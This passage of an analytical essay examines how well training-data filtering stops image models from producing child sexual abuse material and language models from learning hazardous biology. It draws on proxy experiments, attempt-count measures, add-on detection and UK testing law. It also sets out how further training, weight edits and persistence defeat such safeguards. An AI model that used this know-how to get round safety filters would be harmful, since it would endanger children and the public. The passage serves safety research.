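No method found every child, but the best result was much higher than the 75.3% that Kireev and colleagues had reported six months earlier, when they tested only Amazon's service, DeepSeek-V3 and the two together. Amazon's service had found at most 64% of the children in the Conceptual Captions images. It probably did better on LAION-Face because a face analyser can't detect a child who is facing away, and every picture in LAION-Face shows a face.

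Captions help with such pictures because they may mention a child whose face is hidden. But captions alone miss many children, because people often write about something else. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a photograph that includes a child but whose caption mentions only a beached whale. They chose a dataset with unusually clean captions, so caption-based methods would probably do worse on an ordinary web scrape.

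Checking captions as well as images raised recall by about six percentage points on both datasets, but it also flagged many more harmless images. On Conceptual Captions, the combined method found about 100 more of the 1,675 images with children and wrongly flagged about 2,000 more of the others, so the developer would lose about 20 harmless images for every extra image of a child found. The word list probably caused many of these errors, because the method also matched strings inside longer words, as when a search for "hat" finds "that". On LAION-Face, where a language model read the captions, the developer would lose only about seven harmless images for every extra image of a child.

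The best method removed 27.2% of the 2.27 million images from Conceptual Captions. Only about 7% of the full set showed children, so roughly three out of four deleted images had no child in them. An estimated 9,800 images with children remained.

### Time and money

Labelling images one after another is far too slow for a web-scale dataset. For two billion images, the fastest of the combined methods would take more than 10 years and the slowest about 475 years.

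A developer can divide the filtering among many processors. Creţu and colleagues took nine days to filter the 34.3 million images in LAION-Face on eight A100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. At that rate, two billion images would take about 4,200 chip-days (roughly 100,000 chip-hours), or four days on 1,000 chips. The researchers estimate that training Stable Diffusion 1.x took tens of thousands of chip-hours, so filtering the data could take about as much computing as training the model. A large company could afford this, but a university group probably couldn't.

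The commercial services would have been expensive too. Creţu and colleagues estimated that the most accurate method would cost $23,400 for LAION-Face, and at that rate two billion images would cost about $1.4 million. They settled for LLaVA combined with a word list, which found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face and left an estimated 519,000 images of them in the dataset.

### How many images of children would remain

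If 7% of two billion images show children, the dataset contains 140 million such images. A filter that misses 6% of them leaves 8.4 million. Better detectors would reduce the number, but not to zero:

| Recall | Images of children left |
|---|---|
| 94% | 8.4 million |
| 99% | 1.4 million |
| 99.9% | 140,000 |
| 99.999% | 1,400 |

Stable Diffusion needed only a few hundred pictures to imitate a celebrity. This is a loose comparison for children, because "child" is a much broader concept than one named person, and the children a filter misses may mostly be distant or partly hidden. But 8.4 million images are very likely enough for a model to learn from. The models in the benchmark are now at least about two years old, and current ones would probably find more children, but they would have to be extraordinarily accurate to leave only a few thousand images.

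Removing all pictures of people would work better than removing only those of children, because the software wouldn't have to judge anyone's age. About 840 million of the two billion images would show people. A filter that missed 1% of those, the limit OpenAI set for GLIDE, would leave 8.4 million, of which about 1.4 million would probably show children. The child filter would leave six times as many pictures of children, but removing all pictures of people would delete more than 40% of the dataset.

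Creţu and colleagues didn't run a similar benchmark for adult content, so their results don't show whether it is easier to remove than images of children. For a company that doesn't want its model to produce pornography anyway, removing adult content seems the better place to start, because it discards much less of the data. The case for removing images of children is strongest when a developer wants to keep sexual content.

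### Why another test reported 99%

*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reported 99.0% recall for a version of LLaVA, with a false positive rate of 24.4%. Its test was considerably easier, so these results don't show that the problem is solved.

The researchers used 1,364 pictures from a dataset of Brazilian Instagram posts. They searched the accompanying text for words related to subjects such as childhood, family and school, then chose 701 pictures of identifiable children by hand. They left out drawings and children whose faces weren't visible, which Creţu and colleagues count. The 99.0% recall was the highest among 72 combinations of model and question, all tested on the same pictures, so it may be partly luck. The researchers deliberately included confusing pictures without children, which made the test harder than usual in one respect and probably raised the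 false positive rate.

The winning combination's recall fell to 71.7% on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large public dataset. That figure is probably too low, because many of the pictures labelled "girl" actually showed adult women, and the model's correct answers on these were counted as misses. But the model also mistook real teenagers for adults, a serious weakness in a tool meant to find everyone under 18.

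### Children's privacy

Caetano and colleagues left out drawings and hidden faces because they wanted to protect children's privacy, not to prevent composition. They want dataset builders to remove every image of an identifiable child, whatever it shows, because the children and their families never agreed to its use. On this view, a developer should remove these images even if this doesn't change what the model can generate.

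*Large image datasets* (2020) raised this concern before today's image generators existed. It found pictures of infants and children in a widely used research dataset, in at least 30 categories including cribs and bibs, and warned of possible legal consequences. It cites a recital in European data-protection law stating that children "merit specific protection" for their personal data. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but isn't itself a rule, and this one emphasises marketing, user profiles and online services for children. The recital supports the privacy argument but doesn't settle whether someone may train an image model on a family photograph.

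Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two ways in which training can harm the children pictured. A model may reproduce a private photograph, and people have used tools trained on LAION's data to turn innocent photographs of children into explicit ones. Removing a child's picture before training prevents the model from reproducing it, but does much less to stop people from making explicit versions, because a user can give the finished model a photograph that was never in its training data.

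The two reasons for removing images of children, privacy and preventing composition, also lead to different filters. Removing adult content instead, as Thorn's recommendation allows, does nothing for the privacy of the children who remain in the dataset. A developer could satisfy the privacy objection by licensing photographs of children whose parents had consented, but the model would learn as much about what children look like from those as from scraped photographs, so it could still combine that knowledge with what it learned from adult content.

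Privacy concerns can also make the filter harder to build. Kale and colleagues point out that American and European laws on children's data restrict access to the material that safety researchers need. To test a child detector, researchers have to collect and label pictures of children. Kireev and colleagues published web addresses, labels and hashes instead of the pictures. Creţu and colleagues kept their LAION-Face labels private because someone could have used them to test a tool for collecting pictures of children.

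## Measuring whether a filtered model is less able

Even the best child filter tested so far would leave millions of pictures of children in a web-scale dataset. A model trained on the filtered data might still be much worse at depicting children, which would partly justify the filtering. Creţu and colleagues tested this by training models on filtered and unfiltered data and estimating how many attempts a user would need to get an unwanted picture from each.

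### Counting attempts

Creţu and colleagues adapted their measure from cryptography, where researchers describe an attack as a game and calculate the attacker's chance of winning. Here, the user asks the model for a picture and wins if the picture shows the unwanted combination. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. They define the difficulty as the smallest *n* for which this probability is at least 0.95.

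If a model drew a heron in a hat half the time when asked, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success and five would give 97%. The difficulty would be five, because that is the fewest attempts that give at least a 95% chance. The difficulty also gives a range for the success rate, *r*. If a user needs 12 attempts to reach 95%, *r* is between about 22% and 24%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
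|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 22.5% | 3 | 12 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The 95% standard makes the task seem harder than it usually is. A user with a 22.5% chance of success per attempt will more often than not succeed within three tries.

Because each attempt takes time, Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose a period long enough to count as secure, such as 20 years, and check that a user would need at least that long to succeed. At five seconds a picture, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so *r* would have to be below roughly one in 42 million. No developer could confirm this just by generating pictures, because it would take about 126 million test pictures without a single success. Someone with 1,000 machines could also make 126 million attempts in about a week.

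The measure is much better at exposing a weak defence than at confirming a strong one. A defence has failed if a user needs only a handful of attempts to get past it, but even if testers need a great many, somebody else may find an easier way that they didn't try.

The calculation also uses the average success rate across many different requests, some of which probably worked better than others. Suppose that half of a set of requests succeed 45% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 22.5%, so someone who picks a request at random each time needs 12 attempts. Someone who has learned which requests work needs only six.

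### Two pairs of models

Creţu and colleagues couldn't lawfully generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a proxy, with "wearing glasses" replacing "sexually explicit conduct". They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see them as a child, and because the pictures raise no ethical concern.

The researchers trained two models on Conceptual Captions, one on the full dataset and one on a filtered version, and did the same with LAION-Face. All four models used the Stable Diffusion 1.x architecture. Within each pair, the models started from the same weights and received their data in the same order, so that any difference would come from the filter. This control seems to have worked well. Given the same prompt and starting noise, the two models in a pair often generated people with similar clothes, poses and backgrounds,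 but the person from the filtered model looked older.

The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures. Each person rated 12 pictures from −3 (very confident that the picture didn't show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). About five people rated each picture. The success rate is the share of ratings above zero, so a picture that divided its raters counted as a partial success.

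| | Conceptual Captions | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.27 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated images of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Their share of the filtered dataset | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Attempts needed with the filter | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed by a more persistent user | 9 | 7 |
| Drop in raters' confidence, in points | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Average apparent age without the filter | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
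| Average apparent age with the filter | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

The paper plots the unfiltered models' results in a graph but doesn't give the number of attempts. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article for Creţu's research centre, CISPA, reports that filtering added up to 10 attempts. If it added 10 for the Conceptual Captions model, which needed 12 attempts when filtered, the unfiltered model needed about two.

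Two attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%. The filter found about 94% of the images of children in Conceptual Captions but reduced the success rate by only about three-quarters. It increased the time a user needed to succeed from almost nothing to perhaps a minute.

The ratings fell more than the number of attempts might suggest, by 2.4 points on a scale from −3 to 3. For a typical picture from the Conceptual Captions models, raters went from fairly confident that they saw a child wearing glasses to slightly doubtful. But a user can discard the doubtful pictures and keep the one that worked, so a lower average rating offers little protection.

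The filter's most important effect may be on how old the children look. After adjusting for the style and quality of the pictures, Creţu and colleagues found that the filter made the children look between seven and eight years older. With the more persistent approach, they still looked about six and a half years older. A depicted 15-year-old is still a child in law, so pictures like these would still be illegal if they were sexually explicit. But in measuring the number of attempts, the researchers counted any apparent child under 18 as a success. The number would presumably have risen much more if only pictures of young children had counted, but the researchers don't report that figure.

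The count is also less certain because people often can't tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Other viewers might have taken the people in some of the successful pictures for young adults. Filtered models probably produce more of these borderline pictures, so the figures of 12 and 9 attempts are probably somewhat too low.

The researchers trained only one model with this filter on each dataset. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting point and found that chance can make a large difference. Creţu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both models in a pair the same starting point, and the two datasets produced similar results, so the overall finding is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 9 and 12 attempts is less reliable. The LAION-Face model may have needed fewer attempts because it had about 50 times as many images of children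 left to learn from, or because LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures with faces.

Anyone who can change a model's weights can undo the protection, even if the filter removed every image of a child from the training data.

### Playgrounds, mothers and women

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes whatever else is in those pictures. To see how this affected the models, Creţu and colleagues used every model to generate 50 pictures each of a playground, a mother and a woman.

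Filtering LAION-Face made playgrounds much harder to generate, and raters' confidence that an image showed one fell by 2.3 points. Filtering Conceptual Captions made no clear difference. The researchers think enough empty playgrounds survived the filter in Conceptual Captions because about 58% of its images show no people. Every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the faces in playground images are mostly children's.

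The filtered models could still draw mothers. On Conceptual Captions, the mothers were even more recognisable than before, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But the women looked 12.5 years older on Conceptual Captions and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, which the filtered models left out. This is probably because a photograph captioned "mother" usually includes her child, and the filter deletes the picture unless the child has grown up. The model then learns what mothers look like mainly from older women.

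Pictures of women changed less. The filter didn't clearly affect the women's apparent age or how recognisable they were, but on LAION-Face they looked like paintings or dolls more often after filtering. Creţu and colleagues also noticed that filtered models drew more mothers with head coverings, but didn't measure this.

A standard test of overall image quality would have missed most of these changes. The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered models on four sets of reference pictures for each dataset, and found a significant difference in only two of the eight comparisons. Large changes in a few subjects may barely affect an average over thousands.

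The filter also deleted many pictures without children, so these side effects might have come from its mistakes. The researchers therefore trained two more models using detectors with fewer false positives. On LAION-Face, the false positive rate fell from 18.1% to 7.8%, while recall fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%. The table compares both filters with no filter:

| Effect | Original filter | Filter with fewer false positives |
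|---|---|---|
| Playgrounds, Conceptual Captions | No clear change | Harder to generate |
| Playgrounds, LAION-Face | Much harder to generate | Harder to generate |
| Mothers' apparent age, Conceptual Captions | 12.5 years older | 13.6 years older |
| Mothers' apparent age, LAION-Face | 8.8 years older | No clear change |
| Style of mothers, Conceptual Captions | No clear change | Less photographic |
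| Style of mothers, LAION-Face | Less photographic | Less photographic |
| Style of women, LAION-Face | Less photographic | No clear change |

The more precise filter removed two of the side effects on LAION-Face but introduced two on Conceptual Captions. There is no obvious reason why deleting fewer harmless pictures would make playgrounds harder to draw, and with one model per filter and 50 pictures per subject, some of these differences may be due to chance. The shift toward older mothers on Conceptual Captions is more convincing because it appeared with both filters and has an obvious cause, since even a perfect child detector would delete photos of mothers with young children.

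Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to make playgrounds easier to generate again, since more pictures of them would survive the filter. They don't expect it to correct the mothers' ages. If a filter removes most pictures of young mothers but few of older mothers, the proportions stay wrong however large the dataset is. A developer who noticed the problem could try to correct it by adding pictures of young mothers without their children.

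### Would the result hold for CSAM?

Glasses are a small, common object that hardly changes the rest of a picture. A model that can put glasses on a child might be much worse at producing a more complicated combination, so filtering might protect better against CSAM than the experiment suggests. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy may be too simple and that their study covers only pictures with faces, mostly of people whose bodies aren't visible. A more complicated proxy would need models trained on larger datasets, because researchers can measure how much a filter reduces an ability only if the unfiltered model has it.

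The comparison is also flawed because the unfiltered models trained on the complete datasets, which presumably included some photographs of children wearing glasses. A developer who had removed all the CSAM from a dataset would have no direct examples of the illegal combination. The experiment with blond hair and glasses was closer to that situation, because it left images with both features out of the training data altogether. The filter may also have missed some images of children with glasses, so the filtered models' success might not have depended entirely on composition.

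If the proxy is too easy, a user would need more than 12 attempts to generate CSAM from a filtered model. If the unfiltered models did unusually well because they had seen pictures of children wearing glasses, the filter accounts for less of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on everything except those pictures.

The models were also small by commercial standards. Each took about 480 chip-hours to train (five days on four data-centre chips), whereas the original Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands. Creţu and colleagues reply that they were measuring the relative change, so they needed only models good enough to draw recognisable children. They also argue that their Conceptual Captions result is an upper bound on the difficulty of generating CSAM with models trained on larger datasets. With the same filter recall, a larger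 dataset would contain more missed images of children, and the model would probably be better at combining concepts.

This argument is persuasive for children wearing glasses, but it doesn't establish an upper bound for CSAM. For the bound to hold, the larger model's advantages would have to outweigh the greater complexity of the illegal combination, and nobody has measured either. The argument also assumes that the filter's recall stays the same. A large company could afford a better detector than the one these researchers used and have people check the doubtful cases.

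The experiment tested filtering alone, but a company that keeps its model's weights private usually also blocks some requests, checks pictures before showing them and suspends accounts. Creţu and colleagues say they isolated filtering because policy guidance recommends it as a measure in its own right. They agree that researchers should study filtering combined with other safeguards, but doubt that small obstacles would deter offenders, who may be patient, share computing costs and use several accounts.

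Suppose a service blocks 99% of unwanted pictures before the user sees them. If the model produces such a picture in 80% of attempts, a user needs about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of receiving one. If filtering the training data has reduced that rate to 22%, the user needs about 1,360. Filtering the training data therefore multiplies the number of attempts by a little under four, adding nearly 1,000 requests that the company could notice.

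How much this helps depends on what the company monitors. On average, the service would block 99 unwanted pictures before letting one through, with or without the training filter. If the company suspends accounts based on the number of blocked pictures, the training filter makes no difference, because the extra attempts produce only harmless pictures. If the company looks for suspicious requests, the filter helps, because the user has to make almost four times as many and is more likely to be noticed.

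### Choosing better proxies

Most developers face the same legal barrier as these researchers. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, write that developers report either testing proxy concepts or avoiding such tests altogether. Testing a proxy is clearly better than not testing, but a single easy proxy can make a useful filter look ineffective, or make a model look safe because it is bad at that particular combination.

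Researchers could test a filtered model on harmless combinations of increasing difficulty, chosen using the differences in difficulty that Jeong and colleagues found. For example, a developer could filter out herons and test whether the model can still draw a heron in a hat, then three herons, then a heron standing behind a person. If the model needed ten more attempts for each combination after filtering, the result would be more likely to apply to a combination that nobody is allowed to test. If it needed ten more for the easiest and thousands more for the hardest, the glasses experiment would be a poor guide to CSAM.

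A developer can also test the two concepts separately, since ordinary pictures of children and most adult pornography are legal to generate. A model that can't produce either one of them is unlikely to produce the combination. If a model can produce both, the test doesn't show how well it combines them, but research on composition gives the developer good reason to assume it can.

Even for a harmless combination, someone has to decide what counts as success. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and "sexually explicit" is more ambiguous than "wearing glasses". Creţu and colleagues argue that the practical aim should be to prevent pictures that offenders would find useful. To choose proxies on that basis, researchers would need to learn more from police or hotlines about what offenders generate.

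### Assessing a model without generating images

Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn have tried to avoid the problem by examining a model's internal activity instead of generating pictures. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) studied add-ons, small files that specialise an existing image model in a particular subject. Users share these on hosting sites, and offenders make some that specialise in CSAM. A site that generated pictures to find these add-ons would break American law.

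Their method, Gaussian probing, uses the random noise from which a diffusion model normally starts. The researchers attach an add-on to its base model, feed in noise without a text prompt, and record the activity in selected internal layers at each processing step. They average these measurements over the steps and then over many noise samples to get a list of numbers describing how the model behaves with that add-on. They never convert the result into a picture.

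For each noise sample *j*, let *h_j* be the list of measurements averaged over the steps. With *m* samples, the description of the add-on is (*h*_1 + *h*_2 + … + *h_m*) / *m*. A simple classifier then learns to tell kinds of add-on apart, using the descriptions of add-ons whose kind is already known.

If the description had only two numbers, they might be 0.2 and 0.5 for a base model. In this example, add-ons trained on herons usually raise the first number to about 0.6, and those trained on cars usually raise the second to about 0.9. A new add-on that gives 0.58 and 0.52 was probably trained on herons, and the tester can infer this without seeing a heron. Real descriptions are far longer, and the differences between them are less tidy.

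The researchers first tried the method on legal material. They trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the datasets and training settings. The method could separate the two groups, and it still worked well on add-ons from datasets that were not used to train the classifier. For two of the three base models, it could barely distinguish add-ons trained on different datasets of the same type, which suggests that it was detecting the type of content rather than quirks of a particular dataset.

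A simpler method that reads the add-on's weights directly also did well at first, but it relied partly on superficial traces of the add-ons' training process. When the researchers removed one such trace from the test files, the simpler method became much less accurate, while Gaussian probing worked about as well as before. This robustness matters because offenders will try to evade detection, although the researchers tested only one form of evasion.

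They then tested it on CSAM add-ons. They didn't possess these themselves. Authorised organisations kept them, and the paper deliberately omits how the researchers arranged the tests. For comparison, they used around 1,000 ordinary and pornographic add-ons from Civitai. The classifier identified every CSAM add-on for all three base models:

| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | CSAM add-ons identified | Lowest recall consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
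|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The last column assumes that the add-ons were a random sample of those in circulation, which is doubtful. Authorities are more likely to have found the obvious ones, and several may have come from the same maker. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the method can separate these add-ons from others, not that its detection would be near-perfect in practice.

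False positives were uncommon, but they would accumulate if the classifier screened many add-ons. It mistook under 1% of ordinary add-ons for CSAM add-ons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 4% on FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of pornographic add-ons. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody knows whether every pornographic add-on on Civitai was trained only on legal images.

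Civitai's users train hundreds of thousands of add-ons in some months. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 harmless add-ons would leave a site with 2,000 false alarms to resolve. A hotline can check a flagged image by looking at it, but the obvious way to check a flagged add-on is to generate pictures with it, which only the police may do in the United States. A site could instead hold back every flagged add-on, including the harmless ones, or examine other evidence such as the file's description and its maker's other uploads.

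The researchers also decided against adjusting the noise to reveal as much as possible about the add-on, a common way to improve this kind of method. They feared that the adjusted noise might lead a model to generate CSAM, and that a court might treat the adjustment as an attempt to do so. A method may therefore be unlawful even if nobody looks at any pictures.

Gaussian probing can't yet show whether filtering has made a general model safer. It detects whether someone trained an add-on directly on a kind of material, but a general model may be able to produce CSAM by combining legal concepts, without having seen any CSAM. The classifier also needs many labelled examples, and while there are plenty of add-ons, there are few large base models, and hardly anyone may lawfully test which of these can produce CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work. Researchers could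 begin by training many small models on harmless concepts, some able to draw herons in hats and some not, and checking whether internal measurements predict which models can draw them.

### Letting authorised bodies test

The most direct solution is to let selected organisations try to generate CSAM under strict conditions. They could then apply the attempts measure to the illegal combination itself and find out how well the proxies predict it. Kale and colleagues want governments to create ways for vetted institutions to do this securely.

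Authorised testers could stop at the first illegal picture, which would show that the model can produce one, so they wouldn't have to create large numbers of abuse images. If 100 attempts produced none, they could be 95% confident that the success rate for that kind of request was below about 3%. If 3,000 attempts produced none, they could be equally confident that it was below about 0.1%. The safest models would need the most testing, but most of the pictures would be harmless.

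Britain has gone furthest towards permitting such tests, through its planned legal defence for authorised testers. These could include AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

The power became broader while Parliament was considering the Crime and Policing Bill. According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, the bill at first let ministers authorise tests to investigate "child sexual abuse image-generators", meaning tools made or adapted to produce abuse images. That probably wouldn't have covered a company checking an ordinary model before release. The government replaced that power with one to create defences for authorised people who test technology more generally. Hanson's letter to Lord Davies shows that the defences were also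 meant to cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images generated without consent.

Nobody can use the defence until ministers make the necessary regulations, and other parts of the Act have also yet to take effect. In late August 2026, the official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, the section that bans tools made for producing abuse images, still had the label "prospective". The government's legislation website uses that label for provisions that have never come into force, or whose wording will change on a date not yet set.

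The regulations will determine how useful the defence is. If only developers can get authorisation, the public will depend on companies to test their own models and report the results honestly. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work. Independent testers such as the IWF could compare different companies' models by the same method, but they would need the companies to give them access unless the models were open-weight.

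A British defence also wouldn't protect anyone under American law. A company in California could ask an authorised organisation in Britain to test its model, but its staff in California couldn't repeat the test or receive the pictures. The British testers could report how many attempts they made and whether any succeeded, which is all the attempts measure requires.

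## Whether filtering works better on text for language models

Filtering images of children made the proxy for CSAM only slightly harder to generate. Filtering has worked better for language models, at least where the unwanted ability depends on specific facts. Most of the evidence comes from research on biological weapons, where researchers can lawfully test a model on harmless questions closely related to dangerous ones.

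### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with text on hazardous biology and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for about 6,200 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from scientific papers. It kept the documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of them, and a small classifier judged the rest. Because the first stage took so little computing, even the most thorough version of the filter used less than 1% as much as training the model. By comparison, finding children in images could take about as much computing as training.

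The "strong" filter left out the classifier and deleted everything the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase, which contained more science. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 5.0%. Random guessing would score 25% on the hazard-related questions:

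| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Hazard-related questions, choices not shown together | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't compare the possible answers, but on ordinary multiple-choice questions they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

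The keyword search found 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but the web pages in the test came from those the search had already flagged, so the test couldn't count relevant web pages that the search had missed. Only 44% of the documents it flagged in the test were relevant, which the researchers accepted because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

To test whether someone could restore the removed knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Further training can typically undo safeguards added to a finished model within a few hundred steps, so filtering was unusually durable in this 10,000-step test. But the attack took less than a day on two data-centre chips, and the researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't very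 many.

They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material than computing power. The papers they used came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. This may be an important difference from image models, because anyone can find ordinary pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues found that a little further training on such pictures removed most of their filter's protection.

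Filtering also didn't stop a model from using information it was given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up, made them much worse at answering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the text.

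In 2025 the team thought this weakness mattered little, because a person with a search engine could read the same text without the model. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of online posts, that he had been thinking too much about chatbots. AI agents now save him a great deal of work even on tasks he knows how to do, so an attacker who already has the information could still gain a lot from a model that can use it. He worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering, and says that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models.

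For a closed-weight model, the same weakness could be useful. The provider could train the model without the hazardous text and connect it to a restricted database only when a trusted scientist is using it.

### Results from AI companies

Anthropic found a smaller effect when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose or code.

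The classifier that did best in the team's tests was a large model with written instructions about what to flag, but versions of the same model had written the test documents. When the team added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazard-related questions than one trained without any filter. A smaller classifier, trained on labelled examples, worked better when used alone. An auditor of CSAM who has to test on substitute material could likewise choose a classifier that works less well on real material.

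Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and for the largest it made learning medicine take 7,000 times as much computing. This is encouraging because large developers would have little use for a method that worked only on small models.

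Companies say little about the filters they use in their products. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the *Deep Ignorance* study, told Fortune that the large laboratories could easily afford such work but were "incredibly secretive" about it. O'Brien has written that OpenAI reported negative results from filtering, which he found hard to reconcile with his own results and Anthropic's.

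### When removing bad text makes a model worse

Filtering has been less successful when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They then gave every model the same safety training, trained it further on ordinary mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

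| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational text about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning labels on harmful passages | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. The improvement came from the rewritten text and warning labels that the researchers added. A language model rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain their context, for example by turning a web page about a historical lynching into a conversation between a parent and child. It turned the worst passages into requests that an assistant politely refuses. The warning labels taught the model to recognise harmful text, and software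 could then steer the model away from sentences likely to lead to a label.

All the models had refused nearly every harmful request before the mathematics training, so the results mainly show how well their good behaviour lasted. However, when O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of these models, the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than the unfiltered ones.

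Kale and colleagues cite both *Deep Ignorance* and *Safety Pretraining* as evidence that filtering can reduce harmful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* supports this, but in *Safety Pretraining*, filtering alone didn't help.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes. Toxicity on one standard set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, was:

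| Correction | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model that had seen toxic text was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which steering could target without disturbing much else. But strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the other model's, and with more than 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again. Exposure to toxic text barely helped when models were corrected by training on good examples instead of steering.

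O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge differently from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in some way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare information to be rude, and it may need to recognise rudeness to avoid it. But precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can leave the model without it.

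This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers present it as speculation. The studies also differed in their models, filters and tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fits the explanation, since it improved models' behaviour by adding artificial text to the training data and didn't obviously need a filter.

Developers have to remove illegal images such as CSAM from a dataset, whatever effect that has on the model. Toxic forum posts are mostly legal to hold, so a developer can choose to rewrite or label them instead.

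### Facts and combinations

The same reasoning helps explain why filtering worked better for biology than for images of children. Suppose a bird reserve gave a heron a ring with a random number. If a developer deletes every document that mentions the number, a language model can't work it out. But if the developer deletes every story about a heron in a hat, the model can still write one, because it learned about herons and hats from other documents.

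Removing every source of a fact that can't be inferred therefore keeps a model from learning it, but a model can still rebuild a combination from its parts. Those parts are also usually far more common than such facts. Even a good filter would leave millions of pictures of children in a web-scale dataset, whereas a specialised scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so a model might not learn it even if the filter misses one or two.

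Filtering should also work for some information in images, such as what a particular abuse victim looks like. A model can't work out an individual's face from pictures of other people, so removing every image of a victim should prevent it from depicting her unless a user supplies a photograph. This is another reason to expect hash matching to protect known victims more than it reduces a model's general ability to produce abuse images.

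### Knowledge a model can work out

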